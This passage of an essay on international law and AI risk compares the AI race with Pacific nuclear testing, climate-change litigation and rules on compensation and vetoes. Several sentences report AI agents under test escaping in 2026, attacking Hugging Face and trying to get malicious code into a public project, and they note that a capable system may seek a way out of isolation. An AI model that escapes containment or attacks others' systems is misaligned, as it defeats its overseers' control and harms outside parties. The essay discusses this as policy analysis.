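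In 2024 Congress renewed the Compact's funding for another 20 years. The Marshall Islands will receive about $2.3 billion, including $700 million for a trust fund that it may use partly for the people the tests affected. The US government still regards the 1986 settlement as final, so the new money is aid rather than compensation, and the islands had to negotiate for it alongside American military access. That access gave them some leverage because the United States wants to keep China out of the region, whereas Chad has nothing similar to offer either state in the AI race.

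### French Polynesia

France moved its tests to the Pacific after Algeria became independent. In 1964 a committee of French Polynesia's territorial assembly gave the French state two atolls, Moruroa and Fangataufa. French Polynesians are French citizens, so their complaint is against their own government. France put them at risk for a race they had not chosen, much as the race to build AI puts a farmer in Sichuan at risk.

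For decades the French government insisted that the tests were clean. In 2010 it passed a compensation law, the Morin law, which covered people who had been in the area at the relevant time and later developed a listed cancer. They did not have to prove that radiation caused it, which was sensible because doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other. But the state could reject a claim if it judged the risk "negligible", and it approved only about 20 of the first thousand or so claims. Parliament removed that exception in 2017. Since 2018, however, the state has been able to defeat a claim by showing that the person received less than one millisievert a year, the usual limit on artificial radiation for the general public.

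The threshold makes compensation depend on estimates of doses that nobody measured properly at the time, and the state made most of those estimates. In June 2025, a parliamentary inquiry recommended that France abolish the threshold and ask the Polynesians for forgiveness. President Macron had acknowledged a "debt" to them in 2021 but had not apologised.

### Australia's right to decide

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests. New Zealand also sent a frigate towards Moruroa with a cabinet minister on board.

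Australia claimed that French fallout was harming its people. France replied that the doses were tiny, and they were probably too small for anyone to identify a single victim. Australia also argued that, even if the fallout harmed no one, France violated Australian sovereignty by letting radioactive dust settle on Australian territory without consent. It claimed the right to decide for itself whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation, which lawyers called "decisional sovereignty".

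The herder in Chad could make a very similar complaint. Maheshwari and Nyholm would say that France dominated Australia, whether or not the dust did any harm. But Australia's claim faces the paralysis problem again. Coal-fired power stations also release traces of radioactive material that cross borders, so Australia's rule would let every country close its neighbours' power stations. Australia could have answered that it gained nothing from France's bomb, but that answer depends on fairness as well as sovereignty.

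In June 1973 the International Court of Justice ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia while the case was pending. France, which had refused to take part in the case, tested that summer and the next. In July 1974 fallout from one test reached Tahiti, where most French Polynesians live, and the authorities did not warn residents.

The court never decided whether the tests were lawful. In 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would finish that year's tests and then move underground. In December the court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France. Because Australia had sued to end atmospheric testing and France had now promised to end it, the court held that nothing was left to decide. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked for a declaration that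 the tests were unlawful, and that a promise to stop did not resolve that request. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its own case. The court refused because the original case had been about atmospheric tests.

So Australia got what it wanted without establishing the principle. The case also shows how much a government's view of the law can depend on where the fallout lands. In 1954 Australia and New Zealand voted against asking the same court about American tests in the Marshall Islands. In the 1950s Australia also let Britain test nuclear bombs on Australian soil without asking the Aboriginal people who lived nearby. Even if Australia had the right to decide whether its people should be exposed to radiation, that right did not protect the Aboriginal people near the test sites.

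### The Marshall Islands sues nine nuclear powers

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. It argued that they had failed to negotiate disarmament in good faith, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in its view, customary law required. It did not ask for money. Its foreign minister, Tony deBrum, had seen the flash of the Bravo test from another atoll when he was nine.

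The court can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and just three of the nine, Britain, India and Pakistan, had done so in advance. The other six, including the United States, China and Russia, ignored the cases. In October 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three cases without considering whether the nuclear states had broken the law. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the islands' earlier statements had not been specific enough to make each state aware that it was accused of breaking the law. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

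The ruling is harsh, because a state that goes to court has already made its objection fairly plain, and the islands could have written a letter and sued again. For countries worried about AI, it means that a general speech at the UN about the dangers of superintelligence may not be enough basis for a lawsuit. A government that might want to sue should first write to the particular state, identify the conduct it objects to and say which obligation that conduct breaches. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's jurisdiction in general, so a lawsuit against either would probably also need a treaty that gave the court the power to hear it.

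### What protest achieved

The Marshallese and the Japanese fishermen still helped change world policy on testing. In April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on tests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium that month. According to the National Security Archive's summary of their memorandum, they argued that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. American opponents of an AI pause make almost exactly the same argument about China.

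In December 1955 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, partly to deflect demands for a test ban. Governments that didn't want to stop testing could agree to study the question. But the committee collected and published measurements from many countries, so the testing states were no longer the only authority on how dangerous their tests were. Its reports showed that fallout was reaching people worldwide, and the International Court of Justice cited them in its 1973 order against France.

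In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Protest was one cause, but the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the American and Soviet leaders, and by then both countries could learn what they needed from underground tests. The three countries negotiated the final text in under two weeks, and the countries that had complained about fallout did not take part.

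Still, the treaty worked well for those countries. By 2000 the average person's yearly dose from fallout was more than 90 percent below its 1963 peak, according to the UN committee. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but on a much smaller scale than the two superpowers had.

The treaty did not slow the arms race. The United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after signing, and the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The treaty made people in non-nuclear countries safer from testing but not from nuclear war. It may also have made the race easier to continue by removing the part that the public could see.

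The treaty also provided no help for people the tests had already harmed. Article 6 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) requires each member state to provide medical care, rehabilitation and other support to people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear use or testing has harmed, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 requires other members to help, and gives a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to assist affected members.

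No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so most of the burden falls on the victims' own governments. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests, has joined and has worked with Kiribati to implement these articles. The Marshall Islands voted for the text in 2017 but had not joined by 2025. It had reason to hesitate, because joining would have legally obliged it to care for people the United States had harmed, while the United States took on no such duty.

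### How well the comparison fits AI

The comparison with AI is weaker for Rongelap, where people had burns, than for Australia, which objected to doses whose effects were disputed and perhaps undetectable. Experts also disagree about whether AI could escape human control. But scientists argued about how many cancers a known dose of radiation would cause, whereas nobody can yet measure how much risk a new AI model adds. The countries outside the race therefore need something like the 1955 committee even more than the countries under the fallout did. The panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly appointed resembles it, but cannot collect its evidence independently. Japanese scientists could learn a good deal about Bravo by analysing the ash on a fishing boat, even though the Americans refused to tell them what was in it. A country such as Chad would have no similar physical evidence of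 a dangerous model inside a company's data centre.

Harm from AI is also harder to trace to its source than fallout is. Only one country set off Bravo, and surveyors could still find its caesium on the atolls 40 years later. If a criminal in one country uses a model from another to empty bank accounts in a third, the model may leave no trace. The Marshallese tribunal and the French law dealt with a similar difficulty by presuming that radiation had caused certain cancers in people who had been in certain places. A similar presumption would be hard to apply to AI fraud, because fraud also happens without AI and can happen anywhere. It might work for a rarer event, such as an attack by agents that had escaped from a known company's tests.

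The bomb builders worked for governments, while AI developers are mostly private companies, but this difference matters less than it seems. Canada was held responsible for a private smelter's pollution, and the US government showed how much control it has over frontier AI when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Mythos. It would be odd for a government to claim the power to decide who may use a model abroad but deny responsibility for the harm the model does there. A company's role might still change who should pay.

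The AI race differs most from the Pacific tests in the scale of the worst outcome. The United States put its largest tests in the Pacific because an accident there would hurt few people, hardly any of them American. The Bravo test at Bikini could not have destroyed Washington, but the racing states would also suffer in an AI catastrophe, which gives them a reason for care that the United States did not have. On the earlier figures, though, that reason is too weak, because a government that considers only harm to its own citizens will accept far too much risk for everyone else.

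The Marshallese experience of redress is very relevant to AI disasters short of extinction, which would also leave nobody to compensate. The Marshall Islands accepted a fixed sum before anyone knew the full extent of the damage, and could get more only if Congress agreed. A country that settled AI claims in advance on similar terms would probably make the same mistake. The Pacific also gives little reason to hope that racing states will pay in proportion to the harm they do, since the United States paid Japan $2 million while the people of Rongelap were still in exile.

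The 1963 treaty is a more hopeful precedent. The nuclear powers would not stop racing, but they agreed to stop spreading the race's most visible danger to everyone else. They gave up little by doing so, because they could still test underground. The nearest AI equivalent would be an agreement to keep dangerous training and tests isolated from outside networks. That would have helped with the incidents of 2026, in which agents under test attacked Hugging Face and tried to get malicious code into a public project. The two racing powers might accept such an agreement, since neither gains anything when its agents escape. But isolation may be harder to maintain for AI, because rock contains an underground explosion fairly reliably, while a capable AI system may look for a way out. Isolation also would not protect anyone from a model after its release, or from a war over who builds the next one.

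## Climate change and the claims of vulnerable states

Responsibility for climate change is harder to assign than responsibility for a nuclear test, which one state carries out at a known time and place. Almost every country has burned fossil fuels, and a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted. The AI race spreads risk in a similar way, since several developers add to the danger, each can claim that its own part changes little, and many of the people exposed have added nothing. Countries threatened by climate change have also taken their legal claims much further than the Marshall Islands could take its nuclear claims.

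### A question from Vanuatu

In 2019, law students in the Pacific began a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Vanuatu, a Pacific state of roughly 300,000 people with negligible emissions, took up the idea.

The Marshall Islands had lost its case against the nuclear powers partly because most of them had never accepted the court's jurisdiction. Vanuatu avoided that problem by campaigning for the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, a statement of what the law is. No state can block such a request by refusing to appear. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* notes that more than 130 states supported the campaign. In March 2023 the Assembly asked the court what states must do to protect the climate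 and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm by failing to do it.

This route is limited because an advisory opinion does not bind anyone, and the court declined to judge whether any particular state had broken the law.

### The advisory opinion

The International Court of Justice delivered its unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The full text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

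The court applied the duty of prevention to the climate, rejecting some states' argument that the duty covers only harm that passes directly from one country to another, as the fumes did at Trail. It also rejected the argument, made by some states, that the climate treaties replace the older general rules. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States has done, therefore still owes the duty and has to show that its policies meet it.

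The duty is one of due diligence, and it requires more care when the harm is more likely or more serious and when the state has greater means. The court called the standard for the climate "stringent". Governments have to pass rules, enforce them, keep up with the science, assess the risks of large projects and sometimes notify and consult other states. A government breaks the law by failing to take the required care, for example by leaving an oil company unregulated, rather than by emitting greenhouse gases as such. Licences or subsidies for fossil fuels may also count as a breach.

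Each emitter could reply that its own share is too small to matter. The court accepted that the danger comes from the sum of everyone's emissions, but held that each state must still guard against its own contribution. An injured state may pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing the rest. Moral philosophy gives much the same answer to Parfit's two gunmen, who shoot the same victim at once when either shot alone would have killed. A state in an AI race should expect that answer too if it argues that its rival would carry on anyway.

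The court also held that a state can breach its duty without causing any damage. Damage matters only when someone asks for reparation. Even without damage, a state in breach must stop the conduct and may have to guarantee that it won't repeat it. Because states owe this duty to the whole international community, any state can demand both, though an uninjured state cannot claim money for itself. If the same rules applied to AI, Chad could object to reckless development before anything had gone wrong.

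Reparation is harder to get. A claimant has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful conduct and its loss. Some states said nobody could ever show this for climate change, and others wanted the court to presume it. The court accepted neither position and separated the question of whether human-caused warming produced the event that caused the loss from the question of how much of the damage a particular state is responsible for.

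Suppose a cyclone does $500 million of damage in Vanuatu, scientists attribute $200 million of that to warming, and one state has produced 20 percent of all emissions, half of them in breach of its duties. Under a simple proportional rule, that state would owe 10 percent of the $200 million, or $20 million. The court did not adopt any such formula, and it left open when the duties began. But it accepted that a court could, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum when the exact damage is uncertain.

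The judges were less helpful to individuals. They held that a person can bring an international claim against a state only where a specific treaty allows it. A herder whose government does not bring a claim would usually have no way to sue.

### The vote in the General Assembly

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists the votes against as those of Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The American representative objected to "so-called obligations" drawn from a non-binding opinion. Saudi Arabia wanted climate duties confined to the climate treaties.

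The United States, the largest historical emitter, voted against the UN climate resolution on greenhouse emissions. It had urged other countries to press Vanuatu into withdrawing the text, according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*. Britain, France, Germany and Australia voted in favour, while India and Nigeria abstained.

Vanuatu won that majority of 141 governments with a weaker text than it had started with. Earlier drafts proposed an international register of climate damage and a possible mechanism for settling reparation claims, but ICLRC reports that neither was in the final text. The Assembly endorsed the principle and asked the Secretary-General to report, in the session that opens in September 2027, on ways to advance compliance.

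### Payment without liability

Climate negotiators have worked on a fund for "loss and damage", the harm that remains after countries have cut emissions and adapted as far as they can, such as farmland lost to the sea. Vulnerable countries wanted rich ones to treat this harm as a debt. They got Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which covers loss and damage. In return, rich countries got a sentence in the accompanying decision under which the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

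Under the decision adopting the Paris Agreement, Article 8, on loss and damage, provides no basis for liability or compensation. The International Court of Justice read this exclusion narrowly in 2025, concluding that the ordinary rules on state responsibility still apply, as several states had insisted when they joined the climate treaties. The Marshall Islands gave up far more in 1986, when it settled every claim arising from US nuclear tests on its territory.

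Governments agreed to create the loss and damage fund in 2022 and put it into operation the following year. Contributions are voluntary, and by late 2025 countries had pledged roughly $800 million but had not paid all of it. At COP31, the UN climate conference that ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026, delegates noted that the fund had received 176 requests from 119 developing countries for about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. That total understates the need because the fund's start-up rules cap each request at $20 million.

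The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that developing countries would suffer between $290 billion and $580 billion in losses from climate change in 2030. The range is wide because it depends on how much the planet warms and how the economists value future losses. At the low end, pledges so far to the UN's loss and damage fund would cover less than 0.3 percent of that year's losses.

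The fund has also been slow. After floods on the Bhote Koshi river struck Nepal and China in August 2026, its board held an emergency meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million to pilot requests outside the normal timetable. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), written for an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, reports that in Antalya New Zealand still spoke of the first approvals as yet to come. The poorest countries asked for a text calling on developed countries to contribute, but the text they got did not even mention the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

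The arrangement resembles the *ex gratia* payment that the United States made to Japan in 1955. A country can get help without spending years in court proving that anyone did wrong. But because the payments are voluntary, the donor can stop them, and the recipient has no enforceable claim to the money.

### Who should pay?

If rich countries do owe something, they still have to divide the bill. Philosophers have argued mainly about three ways of doing it.

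Under the polluter pays principle, those who caused a problem should pay to fix it. In Henry Shue's version, from *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), a party that has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should take on extra burdens until it has given the advantage back. Most people accept something like this when a neighbour dumps rubbish over the fence. The main objection is that many polluters did not know their emissions were harmful, and many are now dead. About 58 percent of all emissions up to 2019 occurred before 1990, the year of the first report by the UN's climate science panel.

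Shue replies that making someone clean up is different from punishing him, so ignorance is no excuse. A guest who breaks a vase by accident still ought to replace it. This doesn't settle who should clean up when the polluters are dead. One could hold Britain responsible for the coal it burned in 1890, since states inherit debts and treaties, but Simon Caney objects in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005) that this is unfair to living people who had no part in it.

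The beneficiary pays principle assigns the costs of climate change to those who gained from past emissions, which avoids the problem that many of the polluters are dead. Edward Page defends it in *Give It Up for Climate Change* (2012). Someone born in Manchester in 2000 did not cause the emissions of the industrial revolution, but she grew up with schools and railways that coal helped to pay for, and it seems unfair for her to keep all of that while Vanuatu suffers the damage. However, without the industrial revolution different people would have met and had different children, so she would not exist, and it is hard to see how industrialisation made her better off. Defenders can answer that she still holds wealth that came from harming others, whatever would have happened otherwise. That is a fair answer, though "benefit" then no longer means being made better off.

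Under the third principle, those most able to pay should pay the most. Shue also supports this principle. Applying it doesn't require reconstructing two centuries of history, and no poor country has to choose between cutting emissions and feeding people. But two equally rich countries would pay the same even if one had switched to clean power decades ago and the other had gone on burning coal. Caney proposes combining principles, so that polluters pay where that is fair and the wealthy pay the rest.

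International law has moved towards a mixture of this kind. In its 2025 opinion, the court found that the polluter pays principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it. It relied instead on "common but differentiated responsibilities", which considers a country's past and present emissions and what it can now afford.

The case against making the polluter pay is much weaker for AI. The companies and governments in the race still exist, and they have had plenty of warning. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The remaining problem is that a serious disaster could cost more than any company is worth, and then its government, or the richest countries, would have to cover the rest. It is harder to say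 whether countries that have profited from using AI should contribute as beneficiaries, since using a product is very different from building it.

### Does the law already require states to regulate AI?

The climate opinion is about greenhouse gases. Druzin and colleagues argue that states are already under a comparable duty to regulate AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. Experts cannot rule out that AI will cause human extinction.
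2. Extinction would be irreversible.
3. The precautionary principle, which applies to irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law and now covers any threat to human survival, including threats that have nothing to do with the environment.
4. The human right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
5. Precaution means that this duty applies before anyone has proved the threat. States must therefore regulate AI now.

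The fifth step depends on precaution. Without it, a government could accept that it has a duty to protect life and still wait for proof, which might not come until the catastrophe happens.

The first step needs strengthening, because a non-zero risk is a weak standard. Almost any new technology carries some tiny chance of disaster. The paper cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and adds that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. The second figure appears to come from a different survey, whose median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which is still alarming. The climate opinion uses a better test, taken from the UN's law of the sea tribunal, of whether there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The agents that broke into Hugging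 Face in 2026 are a plausible indication that developers can lose control of their systems, at least briefly.

The court only partly supports the paper's third step. It treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and to deciding how much care due diligence requires. It wrote "approach or principle" throughout, without choosing between the two. On this view, precaution cannot create a duty to regulate AI, but it can make an existing duty apply earlier. This is compatible with Druzin and colleagues' argument, because they derive the duty from the right to life.

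The right to life is a weaker basis for claims by people abroad. The main treaty on it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects people within a state's territory and jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2018 that a state must also protect the lives of people abroad when its activities affect them directly and foreseeably. The United States has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

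If the United States fulfilled a duty to protect Americans from extinction, it would incidentally protect everyone else. But a herder in Chad would then benefit from a duty owed to other people.

It is also unclear how much regulation the duty would require. A government that takes precaution seriously should not wait for certainty, but this leaves open what it should do. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and a government could argue that rules like these are enough. Supporters of the race can also appeal to precaution, since domination by a rival with superintelligence might be irreversible too. The best response is that a precautionary government must not ignore either danger, which favours limits on both sides over racing or stopping alone.

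A simpler rule may establish a duty for the smaller risks. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. This is not an environmental rule and does not depend on precaution. After the Hugging Face attack, the US government could hardly claim not to know that AI agents can escape from a company's tests and break into other people's computers. If such agents then damaged a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya would have a respectable argument under this rule. The rule is much less useful against extinction, because nobody knows that a particular model will cause it.

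### What emissions have that AI lacks

The court could say that each state answers for its own part in climate change because scientists can measure that part. Countries report their emissions, and researchers have reconstructed them back to the nineteenth century. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power that each country's developers use to train models, which can at least be counted. But equal amounts of carbon dioxide do equal damage, whereas two models trained with the same computing power can pose very different dangers, depending on their safeguards and who can get hold of them. A state with 60 percent of the computing power might therefore be responsible for much more than 60 percent of the risk, or much less.

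In one respect, vulnerable states' claims are easier to make about AI than about climate change. Nearly 200 states have contributed to climate change, including the ones now asking for compensation, while two states account for most frontier AI. A state such as Chad would not have to account for its own contribution when making a claim about AI.

AI catastrophes also have no historical record from which to estimate their probability. A hydrologist can compare a flood with a century of river records and estimate how much more likely warming made it. After a limited AI disaster, investigators could perhaps trace the system that caused it, as they would after an air crash. Before one, states have only expert estimates of the risk, which differ by orders of magnitude. The court's standard of care is strictest where scientists generally agree that significant harm is highly probable. They agree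 on this for climate change but not for loss of control of AI, so a racing state could plausibly argue that it owes less care. That argument would be weaker if the state had made no serious attempt to assess the risk, because due diligence also requires a state to seek the information it needs to do so.

Climate damage also happens in stages, so even inadequate payments can rebuild a school after one cyclone and before the next. Reparation cannot help after human extinction, so for that worst case the useful parts of the opinion are the duty to take care and every state's right to demand that careless conduct stop, which both apply before any damage occurs.

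This route is also slow. Vanuatu's campaign took six years to get from the students to the court's opinion, and a similar campaign on AI that began now would get its answer around 2032. But states outside the race could start with a narrower question, such as whether the duty of prevention covers software whose harm is not physical. To put it to the court, they would need only a vote in the General Assembly, where neither the United States nor China has a veto.

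## The claim to a veto

The duty of prevention requires racing states to take care but leaves the decision to race with them, while a veto would take that decision away from them. The claim to a veto is the most ambitious of the three, and courts have usually been hostile to it, but the case for it is stronger for AI than it ever was for a dam or a smelter.

### Consent or payment

A legal system has to decide who holds a right and how to protect it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe two main kinds of protection. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you have must get your agreement, and you can refuse any price. Under a liability rule, they can take it without asking if they pay the value set by a court or some other public body. Most homeowners have both kinds of protection. A neighbour has to persuade you to sell your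 house, but the state can take it for a road and pay you the market price.

Accidents need a liability rule, which requires compensation after the harm, because, as Nozick saw, drivers cannot bargain beforehand with everyone they might hit. The law doesn't let a thief keep what he took by paying a court-set price, because the court can only guess what it was worth to its owner, and because the thief, unlike the driver, knew whom he was going to rob and could have made an offer. The racing states fall between these two cases. Like the thief, they know whom they are exposing to risk, but they are exposing everybody, and it is hard to bargain with everybody.

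A liability rule protects people only if the party that causes the loss can pay and somebody is left to collect, and neither would be true after an extinction. A state that had to pay for every harm its AI caused would have a financial reason to prevent fraud and attacks on hospitals, but none to prevent extinction. On the earlier illustrative figures, a 1 percent risk of extinction means 64 million expected deaths outside the racing states, for which those states could expect to pay nothing. If the herder in Chad has a right not to bear that risk, a promise of payment afterwards does nothing to protect it. He needs a rule that applies before the risk is taken, which is the best argument for a veto.

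The racing states could offer to pay in advance instead. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules. Even at $10 million each, 64 million expected deaths come to $640 trillion, more than five times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, so requiring full payment in advance would amount to a ban. Pricing Chadian lives lower would reduce the bill, but it would also make the herder cheaper to endanger because he is poor. If the added risk were 1 in 100,000, the bill would be $640 billion, which rich countries could pay. The argument therefore supports a veto over large risks of irreparable loss, but gives much less support to a veto over every new model.

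Calabresi and Melamed prefer liability rules in pollution cases mainly when nobody knows whether the polluter or the neighbours could avoid the damage more cheaply. That reason does not apply to AI, because a herder in a country outside the race can do nothing to avoid an engineered epidemic or a machine that has escaped control.

They also describe a third kind of rule, inalienability, which forbids a sale even between a willing buyer and a willing seller, as when the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery. One reason for such rules is that a sale can harm third parties, including future generations who could not reverse the damage. A government that sold its veto over the race would be selling the safety of children who had no part in the deal. On this view, no government should be able to accept a large risk of extinction at any price. That would turn the veto into a ban, which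 would also bind people who wanted to take the risk.

### How many have to agree?

Even if people outside the race are entitled to refuse, it does not follow that a single refusal should be enough to stop it. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a member of a group of N people who has to choose a rule for future decisions without knowing which side of them she will be on. The rule sets K, the number of members who must agree before the group acts.

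The first cost, E(K), is the harm she expects from decisions that go against her. It is highest when any one member can act for everyone, and it falls to zero when K equals N, because she can then block anything that would hurt her. The second cost, D(K), is the effort of reaching agreement plus the loss of good bargains that never happen. It rises with K and becomes very steep near unanimity. If six out of ten members must agree, the others can turn to someone else when one of them asks for too much, but if all ten must agree, no one else's consent can substitute for his. She should choose the K that minimizes E(K) + D(K).

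For a small example, suppose ten countries are choosing how many of them must approve before any of them may build a dangerous system. Let S be the size of the stake, and suppose that:

E(K) = S × (1 − K/10)

D(K) = K²

If S is 100, each additional country's approval reduces the expected harm by 10. The fifth approval adds 9 to the cost of deciding and the sixth adds 11, so K should be 5. If S is 200, each approval reduces the expected harm by 20, and even the tenth adds only 19 to the cost of deciding, so all ten countries should have to agree. But if the tenth country realises it is indispensable and its demands add another 60 to the cost, S must be more than 790 for unanimity to be worthwhile.

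| Stake (S) | Best K | Best K if the last country holds out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 160 | 8 | 8 |
| 200 | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how K rises towards including everyone as the stake grows, and how hold-outs work against this. Buchanan and Tullock reach the same conclusion about severe losses. In their example, a town that wants to change how an owner may use his land may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. In large groups, though, they think the cost of bargaining for unanimity might approach infinity. If so, the best rule stops short of unanimity however high the stake. They argue in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, that the cost of deciding is the only rational economic reason for accepting less than unanimity.

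The model assumes that nobody knows which side they will be on, but the United States and China know that they are the ones racing. Buchanan and Tullock concede that a dominant group would never, on economic grounds alone, adopt rules that gave weaker members an equal say. Their model can therefore help identify a fair rule, but it gives no reason to expect the racing states to accept one.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when countries fail to agree. Requiring every country's agreement protects Chad if the agreement is needed before anyone may race, but it protects the racing states if the agreement is needed to restrain them. International law mostly works in the second way, since a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it.

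### What the law has granted

International law has been reluctant to give states a veto over a neighbour's activities that endanger them, although vetoes exist elsewhere in international politics, most famously for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The leading case concerns Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, whose water flows into Spain. France wanted to build a dam that would raise the lake's capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, divert the water away from Spain to generate electricity, and return the same amount through a tunnel before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its agreement first.

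The tribunal in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) refused to recognise a "right of veto" that would let one state paralyse another's authority over its own territory. It found no general rule requiring prior agreement, though states could accept such a requirement by treaty. But France did have to consult Spain in good faith and give its interests a reasonable place in the final plan. Breaking off talks without justification, or systematically refusing to consider Spain's proposals, would have been a breach.

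France had met this standard, and the talks had changed what it offered. France first offered only money, then the return of part of the water, and then the return of all of it. It later guaranteed at least 20 million cubic metres a year and offered to time the flow to suit Spanish farmers. Spain rejected any plan that diverted the water. The two countries afterwards concluded an *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* on the project.

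The award is a weaker precedent against an AI veto than it looks, because Spain was going to get its water back and had not clearly claimed that the dam involved an abnormal risk. The Arbitral Tribunal never had to consider a danger that could destroy Spain. But Spain had also complained that France would be able to cut off the water at will, and the Tribunal's answer is a problem for countries outside the race. The arbitrators, writing in the nuclear age, observed that modern technology gives states many means of doing harm, and that the risk of misuse had never obliged states to get the consent of those they threatened before they could possess such means. This answer applies to a government that might deliberately turn its AI on others. It is less convincing for a system that might escape its makers, because the arbitrators relied on the principle that one should not presume bad faith,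 and a state can lose control of a system without acting in bad faith.

The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* follow the same approach. A state planning a dangerous activity must notify the states it is likely to affect and wait up to six months for their response before authorising it. If they ask for consultations, it must look for a solution that balances everyone's interests. If the talks fail, it may go ahead, but it must still take their interests into account. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) wrote that the affected states have a right to engage in managing the risk but no right to veto the activity, even when its rare accidents would be exceptionally grave. The Commission preferred prevention to compensation because money often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed, which is also the best argument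 for a veto. Australia's claim that it could decide for itself whether to accept French nuclear fallout would have tested the point, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on it.

Some treaties do require consent. In 1988 Nigerians discovered that Italian firms had left thousands of drums of toxic waste in the town of Koko, where a local man had let them use his land for about $100 a month. The Basel Convention, adopted the next year, forbids countries to allow exports of hazardous waste until the receiving country has agreed in writing. African governments wanted a stronger rule because officials in poor countries might sell their consent cheaply. An amendment that came into force in 2019 bars the rich countries that have accepted it from sending such waste to poorer ones, even if the poorer country consents. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the treaty began with a property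 rule and added an inalienability rule.

The Basel Convention works because each country can refuse a shipment of waste, which then stays where it was, without restricting what other countries do at home. Chad could similarly forbid a company to sell a chatbot in Chad, but the ban would not protect anyone there from an AI system that escaped in California. A veto that did protect them would have to restrict AI development in the United States, and only a treaty that the United States had joined could give Chad that power.

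### Objections to a veto

Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the problem of hold-outs with a town that would pay $10 million for a park. The land has 1,000 owners who value it at $8 million altogether, so a sale could benefit everyone. But if enough owners demand a share of the extra $2 million, the price rises above $10 million and the sale fails. If each of the UN's 193 members had a veto over AI, Russia could demand an end to sanctions and North Korea could demand recognition as a nuclear power, even if neither cared about the safety of AI.

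A veto also favours the status quo, because someone who would die if a medicine came later has no veto over the delay. Supporters can again reply that the claim not to be killed is stronger, and that a country can end a delay but cannot undo an extinction. That reply is reasonable, but the deaths caused by a delay are also irreversible.

The poor could lose the most from a delay. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a factory that burns cheap coal, and its smoke bothers a wealthy district. The factory also employs poor workers and makes things that poor people buy. If the wealthy could shut it down, they would get clean air at the workers' expense. Calabresi and Melamed suggest letting the wealthy insist on better coal as long as they pay for it. Applied to AI, this would mean rich countries that vetoed development should pay for the health care that the poorest would lose or get later. Much of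 that care would be cheap, because doctors already know how to prevent or treat many of the diseases that kill children in Chad.

Governments that do not represent their people are another difficulty, since a dictator with a veto could sell his consent. His refusal is less worrying, because it leaves his people no more exposed than before. A rule like Basel's amendment would still let him refuse the risk but would stop him from selling his consent to it.

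### A shared veto above a limit

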